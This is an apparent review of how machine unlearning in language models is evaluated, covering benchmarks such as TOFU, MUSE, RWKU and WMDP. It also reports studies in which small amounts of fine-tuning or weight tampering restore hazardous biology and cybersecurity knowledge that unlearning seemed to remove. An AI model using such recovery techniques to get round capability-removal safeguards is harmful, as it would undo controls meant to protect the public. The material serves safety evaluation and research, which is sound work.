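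TOFU's weakness is that it tests artificial knowledge. The model learned this knowledge in five passes over a small dataset, just before the researchers tried to remove it. Knowledge that a model built up from many documents in pretraining may behave differently. Fan and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can itself harm abilities such as reasoning, which makes it harder to judge how much harm the unlearning did.

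### MUSE: news articles, novels and privacy

MUSE uses real texts. Its news task has a forget set of BBC articles with about 0.8 million tokens and a retain set twice as large. Lee and colleagues chose articles from after August 2023 because their base model, Llama 2, came out before then. In the books task, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is pages from a fan encyclopaedia about it. The model should forget the novels themselves but keep general knowledge about them.

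GPT-4 wrote questions about passages from both sets. One question was what position the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed to, and the answer is treasurer of the Scottish National Party.

MUSE has six criteria. Three reflect the interests of the data owner, who would want the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three reflect the interests of the developer, who would want the model to stay useful and the method to handle large forget sets and several requests in a row.

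Lee and colleagues use *membership inference* to test whether a model reveals its training data. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Their measure takes the least likely tokens in each passage and compares their probabilities in forget-set passages and in similar passages that the model never saw. The score, called the AUC, is the share of pairs, one passage from each group, in which these tokens are less likely in the forget-set passage.

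Suppose two forget-set passages have unfamiliarity scores of 1.2 and 2.6, and two unseen passages have scores of 2.0 and 3.0. The forget-set passage is less familiar in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.25. MUSE then compares this with the retrained model:

$$\text{privacy leakage} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

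If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, the leakage is −50 per cent. A negative value means that the forgotten text is still familiar to the model. A positive value means that the text is abnormally unfamiliar to it, which also reveals that someone tried to remove it. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5 and 5 per cent.

Their results on the news task show how far the criteria can diverge:

| Model | Reciting the text | Questions: forget | Questions: keep | Privacy leakage (%) |
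|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO with KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |

NPO with ordinary training on the retain set almost stopped the model from reproducing the articles word for word, but it could still answer most of the questions it could answer before. Testing only for copied text would have made the unlearning look successful. Gradient ascent came closest to the accepted range for privacy, but it did so by destroying the model's ability to predict any text, including the forgotten articles.

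Lee and colleagues also enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, made four unlearning requests in a row. In both experiments, the models lost more utility as the amount of material grew. Repeated requests are still a problem in recent tests. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) scores several earlier methods, including gradient difference and NPO, from 0 to 1 on all six MUSE criteria. Each method scored lowest on the sixth, which covers repeated requests, with scores between 0.43 and 0.57.

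### RWKU: forgetting famous people

In RWKU, which Jin and colleagues published in 2024, the task is to remove a model's knowledge of 200 real, famous people. If the target were Stephen King, a question could be who wrote *The Shining*. According to Fan and colleagues, RWKU measures how much knowledge of the target the model retains and, separately, its reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency.

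The benchmark does not come with a fixed set of documents to forget, so researchers have to find or generate their own. This is realistic, because developers seldom know every document that mentions a person, but it means that one method may outscore another because it had better training texts. Maini and colleagues question whether famous people are a sensible target. So much pretraining text mentions them that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean, and their privacy is less at stake than that of someone who appears in a single article.

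### WMDP: questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

WMDP is the standard test for dangerous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers don't have to train the model on this material first, since pretrained models have already learned much of it. After unlearning, the model should do badly on these questions and as well as before on general tests. The usual general test is MMLU, which, according to *ICCU* (2026), has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

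A public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. The highest is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, which is specialist knowledge that is a precursor to the highest level, a component of it, or closely related to it. Li and colleagues assume that a model that has lost the middle level will have lost much of the highest level too.

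The researchers first described how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about the knowledge those stages require, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The researchers removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and had the rest assessed for compliance with American export controls. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

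A harmless question in the same format would be: "Which part of a cell supplies most of its chemical energy? A. The nucleus. B. The mitochondria. C. The ribosomes. D. The cell membrane." The testing software compares the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer. Random guessing gets 25 per cent right on average.

A simple calculation helps in reading the scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

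$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

RMU reduced the Zephyr model's accuracy in biology from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. If the model picks at random among four options whenever it can't answer a question, the share it could answer without guessing fell from about 52 to about 8 per cent. A model that picks at random on all 1,273 biology questions will usually score between about 22.6 and 27.4 per cent. A score of 31.2 is therefore better than random guessing, but a difference between 25 and 27 could easily be due to chance.

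Li and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge by privately testing Zephyr on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is good evidence that unlearning carries over to more dangerous facts, at least for one model in one subject. It doesn't show that the model would be less useful to an attacker in practice. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps.

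WMDP also comes with forget sets for biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The method never trains on the test questions, so a low score requires some generalization. But the biology forget set includes the papers the researchers used to generate the questions, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model has unlearned dangerous biology that appears only in other papers.

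Studies of data filtering also use WMDP, because its questions can measure dangerous knowledge in any language model. Li and colleagues designed it both to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning. A researcher can train one model on all the data and another on filtered data, then test both on WMDP. The second model's score estimates how well a model would do if it had never seen the dangerous texts. WMDP alone does not give unlearning researchers this estimate. The filtered model's score may be above 25 per cent, since knowledge of general biology can help it rule out some of the wrong options.

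### Does WMDP still separate methods?

In 2024, unlearning methods got clearly different scores on WMDP. Li and colleagues tested LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, and selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Both did badly on Zephyr. In 2026, very different methods get almost the same results on models of Zephyr's size. The table compares the two older methods with McKinney and colleagues' K-FADE and a steering method from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026).

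| Method | Year of test | Cybersecurity: before | Cybersecurity: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 2024 | 42.9 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 45.2 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 2024 | 42.9 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| K-FADE | 2026 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 58.4 | 57.2 |
| Gated activation redirection | 2026 | 43.1 | 26.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 |

The last method has the best result in the table, but it only steers the activations and doesn't change the weights. A method can therefore get a near-perfect WMDP score without removing anything from the model.

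*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* also reports accuracy close to chance, with less damage to MMLU than methods that optimise aggressively for forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* found a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability, and warns that low WMDP accuracy alone isn't enough evidence of selective forgetting. On Zephyr, the good methods bring accuracy within a few points of chance and keep MMLU within a point or two of its original score, so the standard scores now do little to distinguish them.

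The benchmark has no room left to show improvement on the model that most studies use, but it is still informative on other models. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama base model, it clearly separated RMU from ELM. It also still exposes methods that do too little or too much damage.

### Equal choices, different answers

A multiple-choice score depends only on which letters the model picks. With four options, a model that lacks the knowledge will score about 25 per cent, and so will a model so damaged that it always picks D.

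Fan and colleagues (2025) gave unlearned models the WMDP questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended. They graded the open-ended answers with an *entailment score*, which measures whether an answer logically implies the one the model gave before unlearning. For example, if the earlier answer was "the mitochondria", then "It is the mitochondria, which make ATP" implies it, but "It is the nucleus" does not. The researchers put a few sample answers in the prompt to keep the format of the answers from affecting the result.

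NPO and RMU reduced an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's multiple-choice accuracy by the same amount, but their entailment scores differed considerably. Methods that train a model to refuse also differed greatly on written answers, although they had all looked weak on multiple-choice questions.

The test format matters just as much when researchers measure what the model has kept. Multiple-choice tests did not detect the damage that NPO did to performance on written tasks. They also did not show that direct preference optimisation did well on those tasks. Researchers had concluded that it preserved utility no better than methods that lower the probability of text, because its MMLU score was no better than theirs.

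Written answers are a better test of what a user would see, but the entailment score is low whether an answer is ignorant, evasive or gibberish, since none of these implies the original model's answer. The score also treats that original answer as correct. To tell forgetting from damage, a researcher also needs a measure of fluency or tests of writing on other subjects.

Paraphrasing the input can also raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models. Doshi and Stickland found increases of as much as tenfold, according to Dorna and colleagues.

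### When the two sets overlap

A benchmark can also make unlearning look easier than it is when the material to forget and the material to keep have little in common. MMLU's overall score is a weak test of damage to related knowledge, because a 30-percentage-point drop in accuracy in one average-sized subject out of 57 lowers it by only about half a point. A method could destroy a model's knowledge of introductory virology and barely change that score.

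Li and colleagues built three additional tests that make this damage easier to see. A model has to forget one part of MMLU while keeping a closely related part. They tried an early version of RMU on Zephyr:

| Subject to forget | Accuracy on it | Related subject to keep | Accuracy on it | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
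| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

The method removed physics without much harm to mathematics, but it removed nearly as much jurisprudence as law. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since a model never trained on law would presumably be worse at jurisprudence too. Without a retrained reference model, it is impossible to tell how much.

Thaker and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, made small, harmless changes to existing benchmarks so that a query involved both information the model should have forgotten and information it should have kept. For instance, a prompt could ask which genre the author Carmen Montenegro writes in and what the capital of France is. A model that had forgotten only the author would still name Paris. In some cases, models revealed the supposedly forgotten information. In others, they did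 much worse on what they should have kept than the original benchmark had indicated.

There is reason to expect the second kind of failure from RMU, since a harmless question that mentions a virus may also set off its scrambling. A benchmark that never mixes the two subjects won't detect this. Thaker and colleagues also argue that vague targets encourage researchers to design methods around specific test questions.

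Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism with a new benchmark, *BLUR*. It adds queries that combine forget and retain material, more evaluation tasks, and datasets of graded difficulty for testing whether a model relearns what it lost. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original tests, and simple methods did better on average than newer ones. This suggests that some of the apparent progress between 2023 and 2025 came from fitting methods to the benchmarks. Fan and colleagues point out that BLUR tests robustness to relearning on the forgotten subject but not to fine-tuning on unrelated data.

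### Testing the tests

The criticisms so far suggest that benchmarks overstate how well unlearning works. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that benchmarks can also understate it. Some evaluations give the model so much new information that they teach it the answer again, then count the correct answer as a failure of unlearning. Results also vary greatly between tasks, and some depend on spurious correlations. The researchers recommend that evaluations add as little information as possible and account for the task people will use the model for.

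OpenUnlearning, a framework by Dorna and colleagues, puts TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one software library with nine unlearning methods and 16 measures, so researchers can run a method from one benchmark on another. RMU, for example, was originally available only for WMDP. The project has also released more than 450 models for others to test.

Dorna and colleagues used these models to test the measures. They trained 30 small Llama models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in different ways, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good measure should give every model in the first group a higher score than any in the second. They call how well a measure separates the two groups its *faithfulness* and express it as an AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

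They then examined *robustness* on roughly 400 unlearned models. A good score should hold after *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision and adds no knowledge. They also trained each unlearned model and a retrained reference model further on the forget set, and compared how much their scores rose. If the reference model's score rises by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, robustness is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. The reference model's rise measures how much the extra training teaches by itself, so this comparison addresses Feng and colleagues' first objection.

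| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

*Extraction strength* ranked best overall. It measures how much of the correct answer the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. If the model needs the first six words of a ten-word answer to produce the other four, the score is about 0.4. Membership inference, which MUSE uses to measure privacy, separated the two groups of models almost as well as any other measure, but its results often changed after quantisation. These rankings come from one task and models with one billion parameters, so they may not hold for dangerous knowledge in larger models.

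Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. They made 27 attempts to find good settings for each method, then took the harmonic mean of three scores. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
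| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranks first because it forgets roughly as much as the retrained model. Gradient difference has by far the highest forgetting score, but it forgets so much more than the retrained model that privacy tests can distinguish the two.

The combined score can still rank a method above the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal. The retrained model gets only 0.31 for forgetting, because the forgetting score rewards any further loss of knowledge. A method with scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 would get 0.73 overall and rank higher. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. Scoring each method by its distance from the retrained model would fix this flaw on TOFU and MUSE, but WMDP and RWKU have no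 retrained model to compare against.

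## Can fine-tuning bring back an unlearned capability?

Benchmark scores measure how a model performs immediately after unlearning. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models that they can't download. Researchers have therefore tested whether further training restores the unlearned knowledge. With most methods it does, often after very little training, but only some of these experiments can distinguish restored knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

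### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an unlearned model on more text, and its accuracy on questions about the forgotten subject rises from 28 to 60 per cent. The text may have contained the answers, or clues to the answers or to how the questions work. The rise is recovery only to the extent that the training undid whatever kept the model from using knowledge it still had.

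To tell these apart, the researcher needs a control, which is a model that never learned the forgotten material. It gets the same further training on the same text and answers the same questions. If the control's accuracy rises from 26 to 34 per cent, the text itself taught about 8 points, and the researcher can credit the rest of the unlearned model's gain to knowledge that survived:

$$\text{recovery} = (60 - 28) - (34 - 26) = 24 \text{ points}$$

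If the control also reaches 60 per cent, the test gives no evidence that anything survived unlearning. Subtracting the control's score gives only an estimate, because it assumes that the text teaches both models equally well. It also helps to give the same training to the model from before unlearning, since its score shows roughly what full recovery would reach.

Such a control is easy to create for invented facts but hard for knowledge from pretraining. Most experiments on dangerous knowledge therefore lack one and instead use further training data that should not contain the answers.

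That data can come from three kinds of source. Suppose the forgotten fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors, wrote a book called *Le Petit Sultan*.

- **Part of the forget set.** The model trains on other forgotten facts, such as the title of a different book by the same author.
- **Related but independent material.** The model trains on text about the same subject from outside the forget set, such as an article about novelists from Kuwait.
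- **Unrelated material.** The model trains on something like arithmetic problems.

The first two are forms of in-domain relearning, and the third is out-of-domain fine-tuning. Recovery from unrelated data is the most worrying result for a developer, because a customer could cause it by accident while adapting the model to another task.

Many older tests trained the model on the whole forget set, including the answers. Relearning in such a test is evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning only if a model that never saw the answers learns them more slowly. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison with Llama 2 on the TOFU benchmark. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) or "I don't know" training quickly regained the forgotten answers. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed relearning, but a model retrained without the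 forget set learned the answers more slowly still.

### Training on part of the forget set

The current debate began with several studies in 2024. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of the authors in the TOFU dataset. They then trained it on forget-set questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it to name the others. Before this training, the unlearned model completed a sentence about Al-Kuwaiti's books with "Tensor Law". Afterwards it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*, which was not in the new training data.

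As a control, Hu and colleagues took the original Phi-1.5, which had never been trained on TOFU, and trained it on the same questions. At the three stages for which they report both models, the control named none of the missing books, while the unlearned model succeeded in 40, 30 and 20 per cent of cases. These percentages are rough because the test covers only ten authors. But a model can't guess an invented book title, so any success is good evidence that the titles were still in the weights.

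The success rate fell with longer training because the model's outputs began to resemble its new training data. In one case, it replaced the correct title with "Promise by the River Algiers", a variation on *Promise by the Seine*, the book title it was training on. A researcher who tested only at the end would have underestimated how much knowledge the model retained. Recovery exceeded 70 per cent after light unlearning, but more unlearning made it harder.

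Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on Harry Potter with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the text used for further training, then tested the model with a question about which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model's answer was "Emily". After further training the answer was "Hermione Granger", and after four times as much it was "Dolores Umbridge". This test is less well controlled than the one with invented authors, because Llama 2 had already learned the books in pretraining and so can't serve as a comparison model that never learned them.

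### Facts that give no clue to one another

Deeb and Roger designed a test for pretrained knowledge that doesn't need a second pretrained model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, they start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, a model that had truly lost the fact should have ended up with weights that are not predictably different. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and *U* the unlearning procedure, then removal means

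$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

Their method depends on facts that don't help anyone guess one another. Two examples from their set of historical dates are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. A person who knows the first date still has no idea of the second. The test then works as follows:

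1. Unlearn the whole set of facts.
2. Split the set at random into five equal parts.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of the parts, with the correct answers.
4. Test it on the fifth part.

Suppose the king's date is in the training parts and the game's date is in the test part. If unlearning removed both dates, the model relearns the king's date but still has to guess the game's. If unlearning only taught the model to avoid giving such dates, training on some of them can undo that habit for all of them, and the model can again give 1980 as the game's date. Because the training facts don't reveal the test facts, a tester can train the model on hundreds of training facts without teaching it the test answers.

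Deeb and Roger mainly used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, representation misdirection (RMU), and training on wrong answers. They considered versions that had lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained material. In each test, they trained the model on 628 facts and asked it about another 157. The facts came from the historical dates, MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

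They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was above 88 per cent for every method on all three sets. The questions have four options, so guessing raises this ratio. If the original model scores 80 per cent, an unlearned model that guesses every answer still has a recovery rate of 31 per cent. An unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88 per cent would score about 70 per cent, regaining roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

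Fine-tuning largely restored the forgotten historical dates even when the researchers strengthened the unlearning method, RMU, until accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent.

The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random names and years of birth, taught the model these facts, and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. As a proper control, a model that had never seen these facts was given the same further training. It reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

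An earlier version of the paper reported that these birthdays came back too. After a reviewer asked about repeated names, the researchers found that some names had more than one birthday. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods, so the test is sensitive to small flaws in the data. The corrected result suggests that benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, can make a method look more durable than it would be on pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger caution that this rests on a single dataset.

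They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was still there. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent of them right. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held all of them. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and was 82 per cent on the others. Further training on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83 per cent.

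Failing to recover the facts would be weaker evidence than recovering them. If a method hid each fact in a different way or in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some of them might not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for general abilities. Programming, for example, can't be divided into independent pieces, because skill at one task helps with others.

### Training on related or unrelated text

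A person who wants a capability back may not have any of the forget set. Hu and colleagues tested whether ordinary public text could restore it. They took Zephyr models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material and trained them on paragraphs of general background knowledge based on public articles. They checked that this text did not directly answer the test questions. The models then answered 70 WMDP questions in their own words, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

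| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After training on background text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92. A score near 1 means that the unlearned models wrote almost nothing useful. Some of the improvement may come from restored fluency, since even a coherent answer that showed no knowledge of the material could score higher than gibberish. The experiment had no control model that never learned the material, so it's unclear how much of the improvement fluency explains. In a separate test, training a model on general facts about Harry Potter's main characters made it more likely to continue passages from one of the novels word for word, even though the facts contained none of those passages.

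Hu and colleagues ran an artificial test of how closely the fine-tuning text has to be related to what was unlearned. They taught a model long lists of English first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and then trained it on text without the name "Mark". The pair came back every time after English text that ended with "Anthony", in 20 per cent of cases after lists of women's names, and in 9 per cent after gibberish.

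Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning on text from outside the forget set restored most of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU had seemingly removed from Zephyr. It also restored much of what NPO or training on refusals had removed.

Later work confirms that training on text without the answers can bring them back, but researchers disagree about what kind of text does it best. The BLUR benchmark sorted further training data by topic and reported that data closer to the forgotten subject restored more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the model also trained for longer on the larger datasets. When they trained it for the same amount on every dataset and compared the best scores, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In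 the Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

They propose that the sentence form of the further training data matters more than its topic. To test this, they made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors and asked it for an author's full name, given the place and date of birth. They then compared further training on two datasets. The first had other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. After one fairly long run of gradient ascent, the first dataset restored nothing, while the second soon restored forgotten names.

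This result is hard to explain as new learning. In the published example, the data on the forgotten authors didn't help, even though it contained Al-Kuwaiti's name next to his birthplace. The data that did help contained only other people's names, from which nobody could work out his. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it included the exact full name, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

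*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), however, found that knowledge unlearned with its own method, JensUn++, did not return when the models were trained further on the retain set. The tests covered newer models than most earlier work, including Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 models with three billion parameters and a Qwen3.5 model with nine billion. Recovery from harmless data is therefore not inevitable. But this result covers only one kind of further training, and a model may resist recovery better when it is trained on the retain set used during unlearning than on data that someone else chooses.

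### Comparing many methods

The early studies each tested a few methods. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to try to remove the biology knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests. They then tried six ways of altering the resulting models. Some disturbed the models' hidden representations or deleted weights, and others fine-tuned the models on biology papers or general Wikipedia text. No fine-tuning run used more than 128 examples.

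The table gives accuracy on the biology questions before tampering and after the most effective tampering. The share regained is the rise in accuracy divided by the drop that unlearning caused. The last column shows a score for the quality of ordinary conversation before tampering.

| Method | Biology accuracy before (%) | Biology accuracy after (%) | Share of the loss regained (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
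|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 71 | – | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 93 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 70 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 64 | 84 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 88 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 102 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 91 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 19 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 64 | 85 | 7.8 |

Only TAR, which was designed to resist further training, withstood fine-tuning. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable. RepNoise, which adds noise to harmful representations, was also designed to withstand fine-tuning, but most of the lost knowledge came back. For every method that kept the model useful, fine-tuning reversed more than 30 points of the apparent forgetting.

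Fine-tuning also recovered more of the unlearned capability than prompting did. The study tested two kinds of fine-tuning and five prompting methods, including automated searches and a prompt written by people, on 65 models, which included versions saved at different stages of unlearning. For 64 of them, the better kind of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompting method. After RMU, for instance, the best prompt raised accuracy to only 34 per cent. Che and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what a prompt no one has found yet might extract, even for a model whose weights are secret.

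In October 2025, Fan and colleagues compared in-domain relearning with out-of-domain fine-tuning, using the twelve unlearning methods they had sorted into three families. For in-domain relearning, they trained each unlearned Llama 3 model on samples from the biology forget set. For out-of-domain fine-tuning, they trained it on one of three unrelated tasks: solving school mathematics problems, judging whether film reviews are positive, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both kinds of training weakened the forgetting, but in-domain relearning weakened it more.

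The ranking of the families also depended on the fine-tuning data. Among methods without special protection against retraining, those that lower the probability of text generally resisted relearning from data on the forgotten subject better than those that disturb representations or train the model to reject questions. With unrelated data, the order of the first two families could reverse, as it did on multiple-choice questions, where RMU, which disturbs representations, held up better than NPO, which lowers the probability of text. Direct preference optimisation resisted unrelated data best among the rejection-based methods, but lost that advantage with data on the forgotten subject.

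A developer who expects customers to adapt a model for mathematics might therefore choose a different method from one who expects someone to attack it with biology papers. However, the first family's resistance may simply reflect the damage its methods do to a model's ability to write. Fan and colleagues suggest this explanation for the same family's resistance to prompts meant to reveal the unlearned capability. Resistance to those prompts was more closely associated with resistance to in-domain relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning.

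The two comparisons disagree on some details. Fan and colleagues found gradient difference more resistant to in-domain relearning than RMU, as part of a general pattern. In tests by Che and colleagues, which used the same base model and biology benchmark, models unlearned with gradient difference regained a larger share of their lost performance than those unlearned with RMU. The studies tuned the methods separately and altered the models in different ways, so neither ranking should count as a fixed property of the methods. Neither study compares the results with a model that never learned the biology.

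### When the test teaches the answer

The main objection to relearning tests comes from Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though the authors were invented separately and learning facts about one should not help the model answer questions about another.

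The model had never been through unlearning, so it had nothing to recover. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains accidental patterns that carry over from one author to the next. An author's country might make the right surname easier to guess, or correct options might tend to be longer than wrong ones. If an unlearned model improves after the same training, an experimenter without a control would count all of the improvement as recovery.

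The control also needs to be scored after the same extra training, because that training can raise its score too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested this in networks that store facts as links between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. It gave the same further training to an unlearned network and to one retrained without the forgotten facts, and the retrained network's score on those facts also rose. These networks are much simpler than language models, but the same could happen whenever the remaining facts make the missing ones easier to guess.

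This objection is weak for the invented book titles, where the control scored zero, and for the names that came back after training on other people's names. It matters more for Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice tests. They chose facts that don't reveal one another, but they measured a control only for the invented birthdays, where the wrong options were random years. Questions written by people or by another model could contain patterns that random years don't. A model trained on 628 such questions might learn some of these patterns, though they would have to be very strong to bring accuracy almost back to its original level.

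Another result from Che and colleagues is also hard to attribute to teaching. For six of the eight methods, a single weight update computed from 64 excerpts raised accuracy on the biology questions by more than 25 points. Even if each excerpt had given away the answer to a different one of the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions, and the model had learned all 64 answers, its accuracy would have risen by only about 5 points. The excerpts were also ordinary text, so they gave the model no practice at multiple-choice questions. Most of the observed increase must have come from knowledge the model already had, or from general abilities that unlearning had disrupted.

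A model can be slow to relearn a capability that was only suppressed, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the capability was removed. Researchers sometimes count the updates a model needs to relearn something and treat a large number as a sign of removal. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tested this idea on small networks that had learned an artificial grammar. Further training on a restricted version of the grammar made the networks stop using some of its rules. The longer this training lasted, the longer the networks took to use those rules again. Relearning the simplest rules took longer than learning them from random weights, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

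### How far to trust multiple-choice scores

Deeb and Roger, Che and colleagues, and Łucki and colleagues all measured recovery mainly with multiple-choice questions, which can exaggerate it. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on four-option questions from 70 to 25 per cent, and further training then lets it rule out two wrong options in every question. By guessing between the other two, it would score about 50 per cent and regain more than half of the accuracy it had lost. Without the options, it might not answer any of the same questions correctly.

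Hu and colleagues found a difference of this kind with RMU. After further training, the model did well on multiple-choice questions again, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material. So a return to the original multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a user could get the original explanations back. RMU still may not have removed the material, since other training might have restored the written answers as well.

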